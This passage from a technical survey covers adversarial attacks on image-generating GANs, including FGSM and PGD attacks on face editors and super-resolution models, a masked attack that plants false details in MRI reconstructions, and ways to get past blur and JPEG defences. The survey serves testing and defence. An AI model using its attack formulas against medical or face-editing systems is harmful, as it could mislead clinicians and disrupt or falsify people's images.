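FID also needs many images. The attack by Huang and colleagues caused the same average masked damage (0.13) to AGGAN's outputs on 19,962 CelebA photographs and on 100 faces from films, but FID was 51 on the large set and 129 on the small one. The film faces may differ in other ways, but FID is known to depend on the number of images, and a typical attack test uses only 50 or 100.

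The Inception network that FID uses can be fooled as well. Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Quality Measures for GANs*, used 100 steps of PGD to perturb ImageNet photographs so that their Inception features moved away from the originals. With a perturbation budget of 0.01, too small to see, the FID between the original and perturbed photographs was 7,929. With half that budget, it was 3,013. They also optimised images to match the Inception features of real photographs. These images had an FID of 1.05, although they looked like random noise.

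Those are worst cases, because the attack targeted Inception directly. An attack that maximises a generator's squared error isn't designed to fool Inception too, so an ordinary test should not produce errors of that size. Still, the results show that we can't be sure of visible damage from a large FID or of quality from a small one.

Alfarra and colleagues also perturbed the random codes of StyleGANv2, with no fixed budget. With the generator's normal settings, FID rose from 2.65 to 31.68 and the faces had obvious flaws. They repeated the attack with truncation, which pulls codes towards an average and gives cleaner but less varied faces. FID was similar, at 34.10, but the faces still looked good. The high score is partly justified, because FID is meant to penalise a lack of variety, but it is little help to a tester looking for broken faces.

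Alfarra and colleagues' remedy, R-FID, replaces Inception with an adversarially trained version. With the more robust form of R-FID, the attack on ImageNet with a budget of 0.01 scored only 4.5, and they report 340 for the optimised noise images. But R-FID values aren't comparable with ordinary FID values. Unperturbed StyleGANv2 faces score about 114 on R-FID and 2.65 on FID.

### Matching the measure to the purpose

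| What the tester wants to know | Suitable measure | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Did the attack spoil the edit? | Squared error from the clean output, over the whole image and over the edited region | Whether the change looks bad |
| Did the attack cancel the edit? | Remaining edit divided by normal edit | Traces of the edit in a small area |
| Did a restored image get worse? | PSNR and SSIM against the correct image, before and after the attack | Faults that viewers notice but the formulas don't |
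| Does the generator amplify small changes? | Input PSNR minus output PSNR | Where the damage is |
| Is the person still recognisable? | Identity distance, with the rate of failed face detection | Damage to the background |
| Does a perturbed random code still give a plausible image? | Human ratings, with R-FID as a supplement for large sets | Rare failures, if the sample is small |

People need to judge the images whenever the claim is about what people would notice, which includes any claim of disruption in the original sense. Ruiz and colleagues set their threshold using StarGAN, so a tester with a different generator should show people outputs with varying amounts of damage and find the level at which most of them object.

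The raters shouldn't know which outputs came from an attack, and the set should include clean outputs for comparison. If raters reject 30% of the disrupted outputs and 25% of the clean ones, the attack has had little visible effect. If they find nothing wrong with any of 50 disrupted outputs, the true rate of visible damage could still be about 6%, because the sample is small.

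## What the tests have found about different GANs

Choi and colleagues made the widest comparison, attacking 16 models with the same method and a budget of 8 file steps. One model adds colour to black-and-white photographs, one removes blur, three remove noise and five perform super-resolution. The other six are CycleGAN translators, which convert images in both directions between three pairs of collections. Eight of the 16 were trained with a GAN loss: the deblurring model, the six translators, and SRGAN, one of the super-resolution models.

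### Sixteen models under one attack

Choi and colleagues attacked the models with 50 steps of I-FGSM, pushing the output away from the clean output. They compared the models by a vulnerability index, where higher values mean more damage, and found that the attack generally did more damage to models trained with a GAN loss than to the others.

The attacks barely affected the three denoising models. Their index stayed close to 1, about the same as for random noise. A denoiser learns to remove anything that doesn't belong to the picture, including an adversarial perturbation. The other models have to infer something the input lacks, such as colour or fine detail, and they amplify the perturbation in the process.

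The training images mattered too. The apples-to-oranges model was the least vulnerable of the six translators and the horses-to-zebras model the most vulnerable, although they have the same architecture and training method. The apples-to-oranges model mostly finds red areas and makes them yellowish, so it responds mainly to colour. The reverse model has to process the grainy texture of orange peel, which gives an attack more to exploit. A result from one CycleGAN therefore may not hold for another.

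How robust a model appears can depend heavily on the attack used. A second attack is designed to flatten the activity in the model's internal layers, without regard to the output. This attack left the deblurring model almost unharmed, while I-FGSM damaged the same model badly.

Choi and colleagues also restricted I-FGSM to either coarse or fine patterns. The deblurring model was more vulnerable to coarse patterns, probably because it reconstructs detail from blurred areas. The super-resolution models were more vulnerable to fine patterns, which they treat as traces of hidden texture.

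### Models that differ only in their training loss

Choi and colleagues say that attacks damage GANs more because the GAN loss rewards sharp, convincing texture. The generator therefore learns to build texture from faint hints in the input, and a perturbation adds false hints.

The 16 models are a poor test of whether GAN training affects robustness, because most tasks have only GANs or only non-GANs. All the translators are GANs, for example, and none of the denoisers are. Super-resolution is the only task with both kinds, and its only matched pair is SRGAN and SRResNet, which have the same structure but different training losses. Under attack, SRGAN's output was visibly worse than SRResNet's.

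In an earlier study, *Evaluating Robustness of Deep Image Super-Resolution Against Adversarial Attacks*, Choi, Zhang and colleagues (2019) ran a 50-step I-FGSM attack on eight models that enlarge images fourfold in each direction. Two of these models, ESRGAN and RRDB, provide a second pair to compare. Both have the same 351 layers, but only ESRGAN was trained with a GAN loss. The table gives the PSNR between the clean and disrupted outputs on 100 photographs, with a budget of 8 file steps. Lower values mean more damage.

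| Model | GAN loss | Parameters (millions) | Output PSNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESRGAN | Yes | 16.7 | 9.57 |
| RRDB | No | 16.7 | 14.59 |
| 4PP-EUSR | Yes | 6.3 | 15.02 |
| RCAN | No | 15.6 | 15.89 |
| EDSR | No | 43.1 | 16.14 |
| EDSR-baseline | No | 1.5 | 19.19 |
| CARN | No | 1.1 | 19.40 |
| CARN-M | No | 0.3 | 26.66 |

The 5 dB gap between ESRGAN and RRDB means ESRGAN's squared error was about 3.2 times as large. The typical error was about 85 pixel-value steps for ESRGAN and 48 for RRDB.

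But size seems to matter as well as the GAN loss. The paper states that the two GANs suffered more than all the other models, yet in these figures RRDB did slightly worse than 4PP-EUSR, a GAN with fewer than half as many parameters. EDSR's squared error was twice that of its smaller version, and CARN's was more than five times that of CARN-M. Someone who compared a large GAN with a small ordinary network could easily mistake an effect of size for an effect of the GAN loss.

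The matched pairs show that training for realistic texture is associated with fragility, but they can't separate the effect of the discriminator from that of the perceptual loss, which compares features from another network. SRGAN and ESRGAN were trained with both, while SRResNet and RRDB were trained to match the correct pixels.

These attacks were also weaker than the budget allowed. Both studies used a step size of one fiftieth of the budget, so a pixel reaches its limit only if all 50 steps change it in the same direction. On a small set of test images, the perturbed inputs for EDSR had a PSNR of 41.37 dB, a typical change of about 2.2 intensity levels out of the 8 allowed. A larger step size would probably have done more damage and might have changed the ranking of models with similar scores.

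The 2019 study includes a check that doesn't depend on the attack's settings. Choi and colleagues computed the loss gradient at 1,024 random points within one pixel-value step of each photograph, summed the absolute values of its entries at each point, and kept the largest sum. That sum multiplied by ε is the damage that FGSM's linear approximation predicts. This prediction correlated strongly with the damage I-FGSM did at the same budget, and ESRGAN was again the most vulnerable.

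Choi and colleagues also ran two smaller experiments. In the first, they perturbed only the central quarter of each image, but ESRGAN's output also changed noticeably outside that area, because each layer mixes neighbouring pixels and 351 layers spread the effect far. In the second, they used a targeted attack with a budget of 16 file steps to make ESRGAN change the number 87 on a scorecard to 89. All 20 people who saw the enlarged picture read the number as 89.

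### Why a realistic output can require sensitivity

Ohayon, Michaeli and Elad (2023) prove in *The Perception-Robustness Tradeoff in Deterministic Image Restoration* that part of this fragility is unavoidable for models that always give the same output for the same input and whose task has more than one possible answer. For example, a small photograph could have come from many different large ones.

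A hypothetical model must decide whether a pixel was black or white from a grey value between 0 and 1 that is unrelated to the answer. If it always outputs mid-grey, no perturbation can change the output, but the output looks wrong because real pixels are all black or white. A realistic model must output one or the other. If it must also match how real pixels are paired with grey values, it has to output black about half the time and white about half the time in every part of the range. A deterministic model can only do this by alternating between black and white as the grey value increases. With 100 stripes, each 0.01 wide, changing the grey value by 0.01 is enough to turn black into white, and a closer match needs narrower stripes.

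The theorem states this in terms of the Lipschitz constant K, the largest ratio of output change to input change anywhere:

K ≥ m₁ / √W − m₂

Here W measures how far the input-output pairs are from real pairs, and m₁ and m₂ are positive constants that depend on the data. As W approaches zero, K must grow without limit.

This changes the interpretation of Choi and colleagues' explanation. A GAN loss leads to fragility because it makes outputs realistic, and any other method that made a deterministic model equally realistic would also make it fragile. *Reasons for the Superiority of Stochastic Estimators over Deterministic Ones (2022)* adds that a GAN can avoid this fragility by using randomness, which lets it give different outputs for the same input. In practice, many GANs learn to ignore their random input, as pix2pix did, and some developers leave it out.

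The theorem guarantees high sensitivity for some inputs, but not for most, and it doesn't give the size of the constants for a real model. Ohayon and colleagues therefore measured the average sensitivity of 14 super-resolution models using I-FGSM with a budget of one file step. More realistic models were generally more sensitive under all three kinds of image degradation tested. The main plots leave out models that lie far from the trend, which makes the trend look more consistent than it was, though the appendix includes them.

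The paper's 14 models include ESRGAN and RRDB again, along with two more pairs trained with and without a GAN loss: BSRGAN and BSRNet, and two versions of SwinIR. The paper reports an overall trend and doesn't analyse the pairs separately, so the direct evidence still comes from two matched pairs, both super-resolution models. The link between a GAN loss and fragility is still an extrapolation for face editors and other translators.

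Anyone reusing Ohayon and colleagues' measure should check its scale. The measure divides the length of the output change by the length of the input change, and they read a value of K as K grey levels of output change for each grey level of input change. That reading doesn't hold when the output has more pixels than the input. Enlarging an image fourfold in each dimension gives 16 times as many pixels, so if every value changes by one level in both images, the printed formula gives 4, not 1.

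A sensitive model's output may also change from one plausible picture to another, so nothing looks wrong. To show why this can still matter, Ohayon and colleagues shrank 1,000 celebrity portraits to 32 × 32 pixels, added noise, and restored them with GFPGAN, a GAN for repairing faces. They ran 100 steps of I-FGSM with a budget of 16 file steps, taking the loss from a classifier that judged whether the restored face was female. A different classifier scored the results.

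| Model | Clean outputs classed as female | Attacked outputs classed as female |
|---|---|---|
| GFPGAN | 63.3% | 72.2% |
| RRDB, trained without a GAN loss | 59.1% | 56.9% |

The attack added makeup and jewellery to some of GFPGAN's faces, while RRDB's blurrier faces hardly changed. The two models were trained on the same data but have different architectures, so they aren't another matched pair. Still, the added makeup and jewellery show that squared error and human ratings of quality could both miss a harmful change, because the altered face may look good.

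### A second pathway for the decoder

If realistic outputs can make a generator fragile, restricting what it can produce might help. Chrysos and colleagues designed RoCGAN (Robust Conditional GAN) on this idea. An ordinary conditional GAN encodes a damaged photograph of a face into a short code, then decodes it into a repaired photograph. The decoder isn't constrained to produce a proper face when the code is unusual.

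During training, RoCGAN adds a second pathway that encodes an undamaged face and decodes it back to the same face. The two pathways have separate encoders but share the decoder's weights, so the decoder also learns from undamaged images. An extra loss term pulls the code of each damaged photograph towards the code of its undamaged version. The second pathway isn't needed after training, so the generator is as fast as the original.

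Chrysos and colleagues tested RoCGAN in the same way as the ordinary GAN described earlier, with a single FGSM step of 0.01 on 64 × 64 pixel images of faces. The loss was the sum of absolute differences between the output and the correct image, which avoids the problem of having no gradient at the start. The table gives the SSIM scores.

| Model | 25% missing | 25% missing, plus FGSM | 35% missing |
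|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conditional GAN | 0.8030 | 0.7561 | 0.7650 |
| RoCGAN | 0.8343 | 0.8046 | 0.8211 |

RoCGAN scored higher than the ordinary GAN before the attack and lost less under FGSM, 0.030 compared with 0.047. Its advantage was larger against random damage, where it lost only about a third as much as the ordinary GAN, compared with nearly two thirds as much under FGSM. Resistance to missing values evidently carries over only partly to FGSM.

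RoCGAN's smaller loss under FGSM is encouraging but weak evidence of robustness, because Chrysos and colleagues tried only a single step with a small budget. They say they designed neither model to resist adversarial examples. They also didn't repeat the FGSM test with parts of RoCGAN removed, so it is unclear whether the shared decoder, the matching of codes or better training accounts for the smaller loss.

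### Signals that CycleGAN hides in its images

CycleGAN has another source of sensitivity, which comes from its training method. It trains two generators together. One, F, might turn aerial photographs into maps, and the other, G, maps into photographs. Since there are no matched pairs to learn from, training requires a photograph to survive the round trip, by penalising the distance

‖G(F(x)) − x‖

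Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, noticed that when CycleGAN turned an aerial photo into a map and back, it restored details that the map leaves out, such as roof colours and individual trees. In one case it reproduced the black dots on a white roof, although that part of the map looked plain grey. F, the network that makes the map, had learned to encode the missing details in it as a faint, fine-grained pattern, and G, the network that turns the map back into a photo, had learned to decode them.

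Adding noise to the generated maps disrupted the hidden signal. Noise with a standard deviation of about 3 file steps changed the reconstruction almost as much as stronger noise did. Smoother noise, in which neighbouring pixels change together, had little effect, so the signal must lie in fine detail.

This experiment is not very relevant to maps the model did not generate, because they contain no hidden signal for noise to destroy. A targeted attack by Chu and colleagues is more relevant to those maps. They chose an aerial photograph, started from an unrelated map, and used gradient descent to change the map until G produced the photograph. The change was invisible, and the attack worked from almost any starting map.

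"CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography" describes CycleGAN's training as a continual attack on one generator, G, by the other, F. Unlike a network under ordinary attack, G also benefits when the attack succeeds, because using the signal hidden in F's output lowers G's own loss. Consistent with this, the perturbation needed for the targeted attack shrank as training went on.

The generator G was also close to linear along the directions F uses, so a straight-line approximation works fairly well there. Chu and colleagues edited a tree into a photograph and recorded how the generated map changed. When they added a larger or smaller fraction of that change to the original map, G's output changed roughly in proportion. G may not be as close to linear in the directions an FGSM attack would choose.

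The direction of translation should therefore matter in tests. A generator that has to add detail, such as one that turns maps into photographs, is more likely to rely on faint signals than one that removes detail. This can't explain the fragility of SRGAN or ESRGAN, whose training includes no round trip.

Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko (2019), in *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs*, found the same behavior in two other translators, UNIT and MUNIT, when these were trained with a round-trip loss. It also appeared when CycleGAN replaced one computer-generated actor with another, even though nothing needed to be hidden in that task.

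One proposed defence adds random noise to the translated image during training, before the second generator reconstructs the original. The noise destroys hidden signals, so the generators have to rely on what is visible. Another adds a "guess" discriminator, which receives the original and the reconstruction in random order and has to tell which is which. This is much easier than a discriminator's usual task, because a discriminator normally never sees a real and a generated version of the same scene.

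To measure sensitivity, Bashkirova and colleagues added noise of increasing strength to the translated images and totaled how much the reconstructions changed. Lower values are better, and values can be compared only within the same column.

| Model | Video-game street scenes | Aerial photographs |
|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | 446.9 | 251.2 |
| CycleGAN with noise | 94.2 | 222.2 |
| CycleGAN with guess discriminator | 212.6 | 235.4 |
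| CycleGAN with both | 150.6 | 238.3 |
| UNIT | 361.5 | 528.2 |
| MUNIT with round-trip loss | 244.9 | 687.3 |

Training with noise reduced sensitivity by 79% on the street scenes but by only 12% on the aerial photographs. Neither defence made the translations worse. On the street scenes, the share of correctly labelled pixels, averaged over classes, rose from 23% to 24% with either one.

A more direct test for hidden signals replaced each colour in the translated image with the nearest colour that a real label map could contain, which wipes out faint patterns. On the street scenes, this raised CycleGAN's reconstruction error by 27.4, but by only 9.2 with the noise defence and 6.1 with both defences. Combining the defences therefore removed more of the hidden signal than the noise defence alone, even though it left the model more sensitive to noise.

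These results do not show that the defended models would withstand FGSM. The noise defence and the sensitivity test both use random noise, and training on random noise gave a classifier almost no protection in the original FGSM experiments. A proper test would run I-FGSM on the defended generators with the same attack budgets as on the original CycleGAN.

### Changes that a pixel budget doesn't cover

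Wang, Cho and Yoon (2020), in *Deceiving Image-to-Image Translation Networks for Autonomous Driving with Adversarial Perturbations*, attacked pix2pix and CycleGAN, image translators that developers of self-driving cars can use to make realistic street scenes for training. Instead of FGSM, they tried noise patterns that each work on many images, small shifts of individual pixels, and rotation, scaling and movement of the whole image.

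The noise patterns came from attacking an ordinary image classifier, so they test whether noise made for a classifier also harms an image translator. Wang and colleagues tried size limits from 10 to 2,000 for the noise. On horses and zebras, the outputs changed most at a limit of 500, which the researchers interpret as a threshold beyond which translation breaks down.

That threshold is doubtful. The paper gives no unit for the limit on the largest change, but on the usual 0-to-255 scale no pixel can change by more than 255. Limits of 500, 1,000 and 2,000 would then all permit the same perturbations, and any difference in results would come from the search.

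The pixel shifts give clearer results. The table shows their effect when applied to the label maps from which pix2pix generates street scenes. The last column gives the share of pixels in the generated scene that a separate network labelled correctly, which was 0.66 without an attack.

| Shift limit | Change in input (LPIPS) | Change in output (LPIPS) | Pixels labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
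| 1 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

Even the smallest shift nearly halved the accuracy, so the generated scenes were much less useful. The LPIPS results are harder to interpret. The output distance stayed at about 0.33 while the input distance grew almost fivefold, and most of the noise patterns gave nearly the same value. The study reports no control with repeated runs or random noise, so it is unclear how much of that distance the attack caused.

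Wang and colleagues also perturbed the target images during training and found that this did more damage. Most of their LPIPS distances above 0.5 for pix2pix come from these experiments, which measure the effect of tampering with the training data, a different risk from an attack on a finished generator.

Simple rotation was sometimes enough to make a GAN fail. In one example, CycleGAN failed to turn a zebra into a horse after the picture was rotated by 2 degrees. At a sharp edge, such a rotation can change a pixel from black to white, which is far beyond any budget in an FGSM test. For a camera on a moving car, a tester should therefore check small rotations and shifts separately.

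### Recent attacks on medical and super-resolution models

Recent work in applied fields tends to use iterated attacks instead of plain FGSM. *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack against Arbitrary-scale Super-resolution (2025)* points out that the attack by Choi and colleagues depends on the output's resolution, because it maximises damage over the whole enlarged image. This is a weakness against newer models that can enlarge a picture by any factor, since the attacker may not know which size the user will choose.

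*RefSR-Adv (2026)* attacks models that enlarge a small photograph using a sharp reference photograph of similar content. The attack perturbs only the reference, with 50 steps of PGD and a budget of 8 file steps. Its four targets include convolutional, Transformer and Mamba networks, a selection meant to cover different architectures, not to compare GANs with other models. A GAN generator that takes two images needs a separate test for each, since an attacker may control only one.

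In medical imaging, an attack may need to change one small detail and leave the rest of the scan alone. *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* does this by minimising a loss with two parts:

‖m(F(z′) − t)‖² / |m| + ‖(1 − m)(F(z′) − F(z))‖² / |1 − m|

Here F is the reconstruction network, z the raw scanner data, z′ the perturbed data and t a target image containing a false detail. The mask m is 1 in the region where the detail should appear and 0 elsewhere, and |m| is the number of pixels in that region. The first part makes the region match the target, and the second keeps everything else close to the clean reconstruction. Without the division by |m|, a detail covering 1% of the scan would carry very little weight.

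The attack starts from random noise and keeps the best perturbation it finds. The paper calls it masked iterative FGSM, though the random start makes it a form of PGD. It needs only usable gradients, so the same loss could be used to test a GAN that reconstructs scans, or a face editor that should change only the mouth.

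## Testing a GAN that has been defended

A developer whose generator fails these tests can retrain it on perturbed images or clean up each image before the generator receives it. Either defence can stop FGSM but fail against a stronger attack, and either can make ordinary output worse. A tester therefore needs to use attacks that take the defence into account and to measure how well the defended GAN handles clean photographs.

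### Adversarial training for generators

In adversarial training, a classifier learns to give the right label to images that an attack has perturbed. A GAN has no labels, so Ruiz and colleagues put the perturbations into the GAN's own loss. With a photograph x and an instruction c, the usual loss is

E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(x, c)))]

To train the generator against attacks, Ruiz and colleagues add a perturbation η to the photograph it receives:

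E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(x + η, c)))]

The generator now has to make a convincing picture from an attacked photograph. A further version also perturbs both kinds of image that the discriminator sees:

E[log D(x + η₁)] + E[log(1 − D(G(x + η₂, c) + η₃))]

Here η₁ changes the real photograph, η₂ the generator's input and η₃ the generated picture.

Neither of the modified losses requires the output for an attacked photograph to match the output for the clean one. The discriminator accepts any convincing face, so the generator could satisfy both losses by returning a picture of the wrong person. StarGAN's full training loss limits this because it also requires the edited picture to convert back into the original.

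*Adversarial Gradient Forcing for Robust Few-Step Autoregressive Video Generation* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trains a generator that makes a video in blocks, each based on the blocks before it. The method uses the gradient to find a harmful perturbation of one block, scales it to a fixed root-mean-square size instead of taking signs, and trains on the clean and perturbed versions together. For the first half of training, a matching term keeps the predictions for the two versions close. The generator learns to match the distribution of a larger model, so it is not a GAN.

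On four-minute videos, this method scored 84.82 for quality, compared with 82.47 for an earlier method without perturbations. The score fell to 82.75 without the matching term, and to 75.11 when Gaussian noise of the same size replaced the chosen perturbation, which was worse than using no perturbation. These results may not carry over to a face editor, but they are a good reason to try a matching term there.

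### What FGSM missed on StarGAN

Ruiz and colleagues trained StarGAN for 50,000 iterations on perturbations from ten-step PGD with a budget of 0.1. They then attacked it with half that budget, 0.05, using ten steps of 0.01 for I-FGSM and PGD. They also tested a defense that applies a Gaussian blur, with a standard deviation of 1.5 pixels, to the photograph before it reaches the generator. They computed the attack gradients through the blur. The table gives the share of outputs disrupted, with the average squared error in brackets.

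| Defence | FGSM | I-FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% (0.377) | 100% (1.011) | 100% (0.981) |
| Blur | 37.6% (0.048) | 89.6% (0.138) | 89.2% (0.133) |
| Generator training | 15.6% (0.032) | 96.0% (0.183) | 95.2% (0.186) |
| Generator and discriminator training | 17.2% (0.036) | 87.6% (0.138) | 87.6% (0.136) |
| Generator training and blur | 21.6% (0.039) | 63.2% (0.100) | 61.2% (0.099) |
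| Generator and discriminator training and blur | 10.4% (0.026) | 36.8% (0.062) | 37.2% (0.062) |

About 83% of outputs survived FGSM when both of the GAN's networks had been trained to resist attack, so a tester who used only FGSM would have called the model largely safe. PGD disrupted 87.6% of the same model's outputs with the same perturbation budget.

Testing with FGSM also ranked the two kinds of training in the wrong order. When only the generator had trained on perturbed images, FGSM disrupted slightly fewer outputs than with the other kind of training, while PGD disrupted more. The percentages are consistent with a test of 250 outputs, so the difference was only four outputs under FGSM, compared with 19 under PGD.

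Under PGD, training both networks still cut the squared error from 0.981 to 0.136, a factor of seven, but most outputs stayed above the threshold of 0.05. Blur alone did about as well and needed no retraining. Combining the two defences worked much better than using either alone.

Even 37.2% may be too low, because ten steps of 0.01 are only just enough for a pixel to cross the allowed range once. As with GANimation, the defended StarGAN needs a test with more steps.

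The undefended model's squared error under PGD was 0.981, whereas ten-step PGD with the same budget produced 1.365 in another of their StarGAN experiments. The two experiments may have used different images, or the baseline here may be a newly trained model. A developer should compare a defended model with an undefended one trained on the same data for the same number of iterations, because a public model may differ in ways other than the defense.

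### How training can spoil the gradient

A model has gradient masking when harmful perturbations exist within the budget but its gradient doesn't lead an attacker to them. Adversarial training with FGSM can cause this, because the model can lower its training loss either by becoming robust or by curving the loss surface near each image so that FGSM produces a harmless perturbation.

A loss with a single input value shows how this works:

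L(η) = 1 + 0.1η + 50 · max(0, −η − 0.01)

At η = 0 the slope is 0.1, so FGSM with a budget of 0.05 moves to η = 0.05 and raises the loss from 1 to 1.005. At the other end of the allowed range, η = −0.05, the loss is 2.995. I-FGSM takes more steps but doesn't find this higher loss, because it also starts at zero and follows the same slope. PGD finds it if its random start is below −0.01, which happens 40% of the time. With five starts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 92%.

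*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) reports this fault in Inception v3, an image classifier trained on one-step perturbations. The attack was a variant of FGSM that aims for the label the model considers least likely. The trained classifier got 26.6% of images wrong when the attack used its own gradient, but 36.3% when the perturbations came from an ordinary model, Inception v4, so the attack did more damage without access to the classifier's gradient. An ordinary Inception v3 showed the opposite pattern, getting 69.6% of images wrong when the attack used its own gradient and 43.8% under the best transferred attack.

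The trained model's gradient was longer on average than the ordinary model's (0.17 compared with 0.10), but it pointed in a less useful direction. The cosine similarity between the one-step and multi-step perturbations fell from 0.13 to 0.02. Taking a small random step before measuring the gradient made the one-step attack considerably stronger.

This kind of failure can also appear suddenly. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) describes "catastrophic overfitting" as a central obstacle to low-compute adversarial training. It occurs when a classifier that trains on one-step attacks abruptly loses nearly all its robustness. In an experiment from *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch (a single pass through the training data), while the classifier continued to resist FGSM throughout. Measurements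 every 100 batches showed that accuracy on clean images rose as robustness collapsed, so neither an FGSM test nor a check on clean images would have revealed the collapse.

These results come from classifiers, but developers have another reason not to train a generator on plain FGSM. If the loss is the distance from the clean output, FGSM has no gradient to follow, and the generator would train on something close to random noise.

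### Checking whether the attack still works

The simplest check, as with an undefended generator, is to run PGD with more steps and restarts. *MemLoss* (2025) runs this check on a defended classifier and finds that the classifier's accuracy drops only slightly, which is the desired result.

A transferred attack can reveal gradient masking that extra steps miss. The tester can compute perturbations on an undefended version of the same generator and feed the perturbed photographs to the defended one. If these do more damage than perturbations computed on the defended generator, its gradient is masked. The tester can also try many random perturbations within the budget, none of which should succeed where PGD fails. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* suggests trying 100,000 or more per image.

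Another check is to remove the limit on the attack. A classifier should then get every image wrong, because the attacker can change the image into anything. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), an iterated attack with a budget of 255 file steps, the full range of a pixel, still left one classifier with 16% accuracy, which exposed gradient masking. An unlimited attack on a generator can replace the input photograph with any other, so it should move the output at least as far as swapping in a picture of someone else does.

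Passing all these checks doesn't prove that a defence works. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) describes a defence that adds random noise inside a classifier and shows none of the usual warning signs. The defence still failed once the attack averaged the gradient over the noise. A tester has to understand the defence well enough to design an attack for it.

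### Attacking through blur and compression

Many defences alter the photograph before it reaches the generator. A blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood, so fine patterns of positive and negative changes largely cancel. A blur with a standard deviation of 1.5 pixels reduces random ±ε noise to about 19% of its original strength, but it leaves a slight brightening across a broad patch almost unchanged. An attacker who computes the gradient through the blur can favour these coarse patterns, which helps explain why PGD still disrupted 89.2% of outputs when blur was the only defence.

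An attacker who doesn't know about the blur does much worse. Ruiz and colleagues found that even a weak blur can make a disruption useless and preserve the quality of the edit. They therefore designed an attack for blur of unknown type and strength, which uses a different blur at each step:

xₜ₊₁ = clip( xₜ + a · sign(∇L(G(fₖ(xₜ)), r)) )

Here fₖ is one of K blurs, and k moves to the next blur after every step and returns to 1 after K. The sign is for pushing the output away from r. (The published formula has fₖ(G(xₜ)), which blurs the output, although the defence blurs the input. It also uses the full budget ε as the step size.)

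The alternative is to average the loss over all K blurs before each step, which is called expectation over transformation. The two attacks did about equally well overall. Cycling was better against strong Gaussian blurs, and averaging was usually better against box blurs, which give every pixel in a square the same weight. Cycling is roughly K times faster because each step needs only one forward and backward pass through the generator.

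JPEG compression causes a different problem. It rounds numbers, and rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so backpropagation returns no useful gradient. "Obfuscated Gradients" runs the real compression in the forward pass and, in the backward pass, treats it as if it left the image unchanged. This is reasonable because the compressed image looks much like the original. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack may need more steps. For a defence that resizes images at random, the attack averages the gradient over many random sizes.

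"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" tested attacks designed to get around obstructed gradients on nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven of the nine relied on obstructing the gradient, and the attacks broke six of those completely and one partially. Adversarial training with PGD was one of the two that did not rely on it. A tester should report how a defended GAN performs against an attack that ignores the defence's preprocessing and against one that accounts for it, because only the second is a white-box result.

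### Robustness that costs too much quality

A GAN can pass every attack in this section without doing its job. A generator that returns the same grey picture for every photograph is completely robust, because no perturbation can change its output. An editor that returns every photograph unedited is almost as robust. With a perturbation budget of 0.05, its squared error can't exceed 0.0025, far below the threshold of 0.05.

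A weaker form of the same problem is harder to spot. Suppose a developer blends each output equally with a fixed grey image. This halves every difference between the clean and disrupted outputs, so the squared error falls to a quarter of its original value. An error of 0.136, the average for StarGAN with both networks trained, would become 0.034 and no longer count as a disruption. The generator would be no better at resisting attacks, and all its pictures would be washed out.

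Ruiz and colleagues do not report how well their defended models edit clean photographs, so some of the drop from 0.981 to 0.136 could come from weaker or blurrier edits. To rule this out, a tester would show people the defended and undefended models' outputs on clean photographs and check how often each model makes the requested edit.

Choi and colleagues did measure both effects when they tested five defences on their image-to-image models:

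- JPEG compression
- random resizing
- bit reduction, which leaves fewer possible values for each pixel
- self-ensembling, which runs flipped and rotated copies through the model, turns the outputs back and averages them
- adversarial training with I-FGSM

They attacked with I-FGSM and used their vulnerability index, where a value of 1 means the output degrades about as much as the input. To measure clean quality, they compared the outputs for unattacked images with the correct images.

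All five defences lowered the index, but it stayed above 1. JPEG compression lowered it the most and did the most harm to quality on clean inputs. Self-ensembling preserved that quality best, followed by adversarial training. In the examples from EDSR, a super-resolution model, every defence except self-ensembling visibly damaged the enlarged picture even without an attack. With an attack, the damage was still clear under all five defences.

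Choi and colleagues explain why defences designed for classifiers suit these models poorly. Light compression rarely changes what a photograph shows, so a classifier will usually give it the same label, but a super-resolution model builds its output from the fine detail that compression removes. A low index for JPEG may therefore partly mean that the model has less detail to amplify, whether from the attack or from the photograph. Plotting attack damage against clean quality for several strengths of each defence gives the fairest comparison, since a single setting can make either one look good.

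### Perturbing the discriminator's input to improve training

Some papers add FGSM-style perturbations to GAN training for a different purpose, to make training faster or steadier. *Adversarial symmetric GANs* (2019) argues that adversarial noise in the discriminator's gradient misleads the generator, which learns from that gradient. It proposes training the discriminator on perturbed versions of both real and generated images.

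Liu and Hsieh (2018), in *Rob-GAN*, perturb only the real images, using PGD. They argue that if tiny changes can sway the discriminator, the generator can win by making tiny changes and learns little. In their notation, the generator's weights w must move far enough to satisfy

1 ≤ L_D · L_G · ‖change in w‖

for the discriminator's verdict to go from fake to real. L_D and L_G measure how sensitive the discriminator and generator are. A large L_D permits a very small change in w. But the formula gives only a minimum, so it doesn't prove that the generator will learn slowly.

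The experiments are better evidence. Liu and Hsieh report that training converged three to seven times faster when it included the attack. On 143 classes of ImageNet, Rob-GAN overtook SNGAN, a strong GAN of the time, after 25 epochs at 64 × 64 pixels and 50 epochs at 128 × 128. Its discriminator, which also classifies images, was more robust than a classifier with ordinary adversarial training. Under PGD with a budget of 0.03 on the −1-to-1 scale, the discriminator classified 13.7% of images correctly, compared with 8.3% for the classifier.

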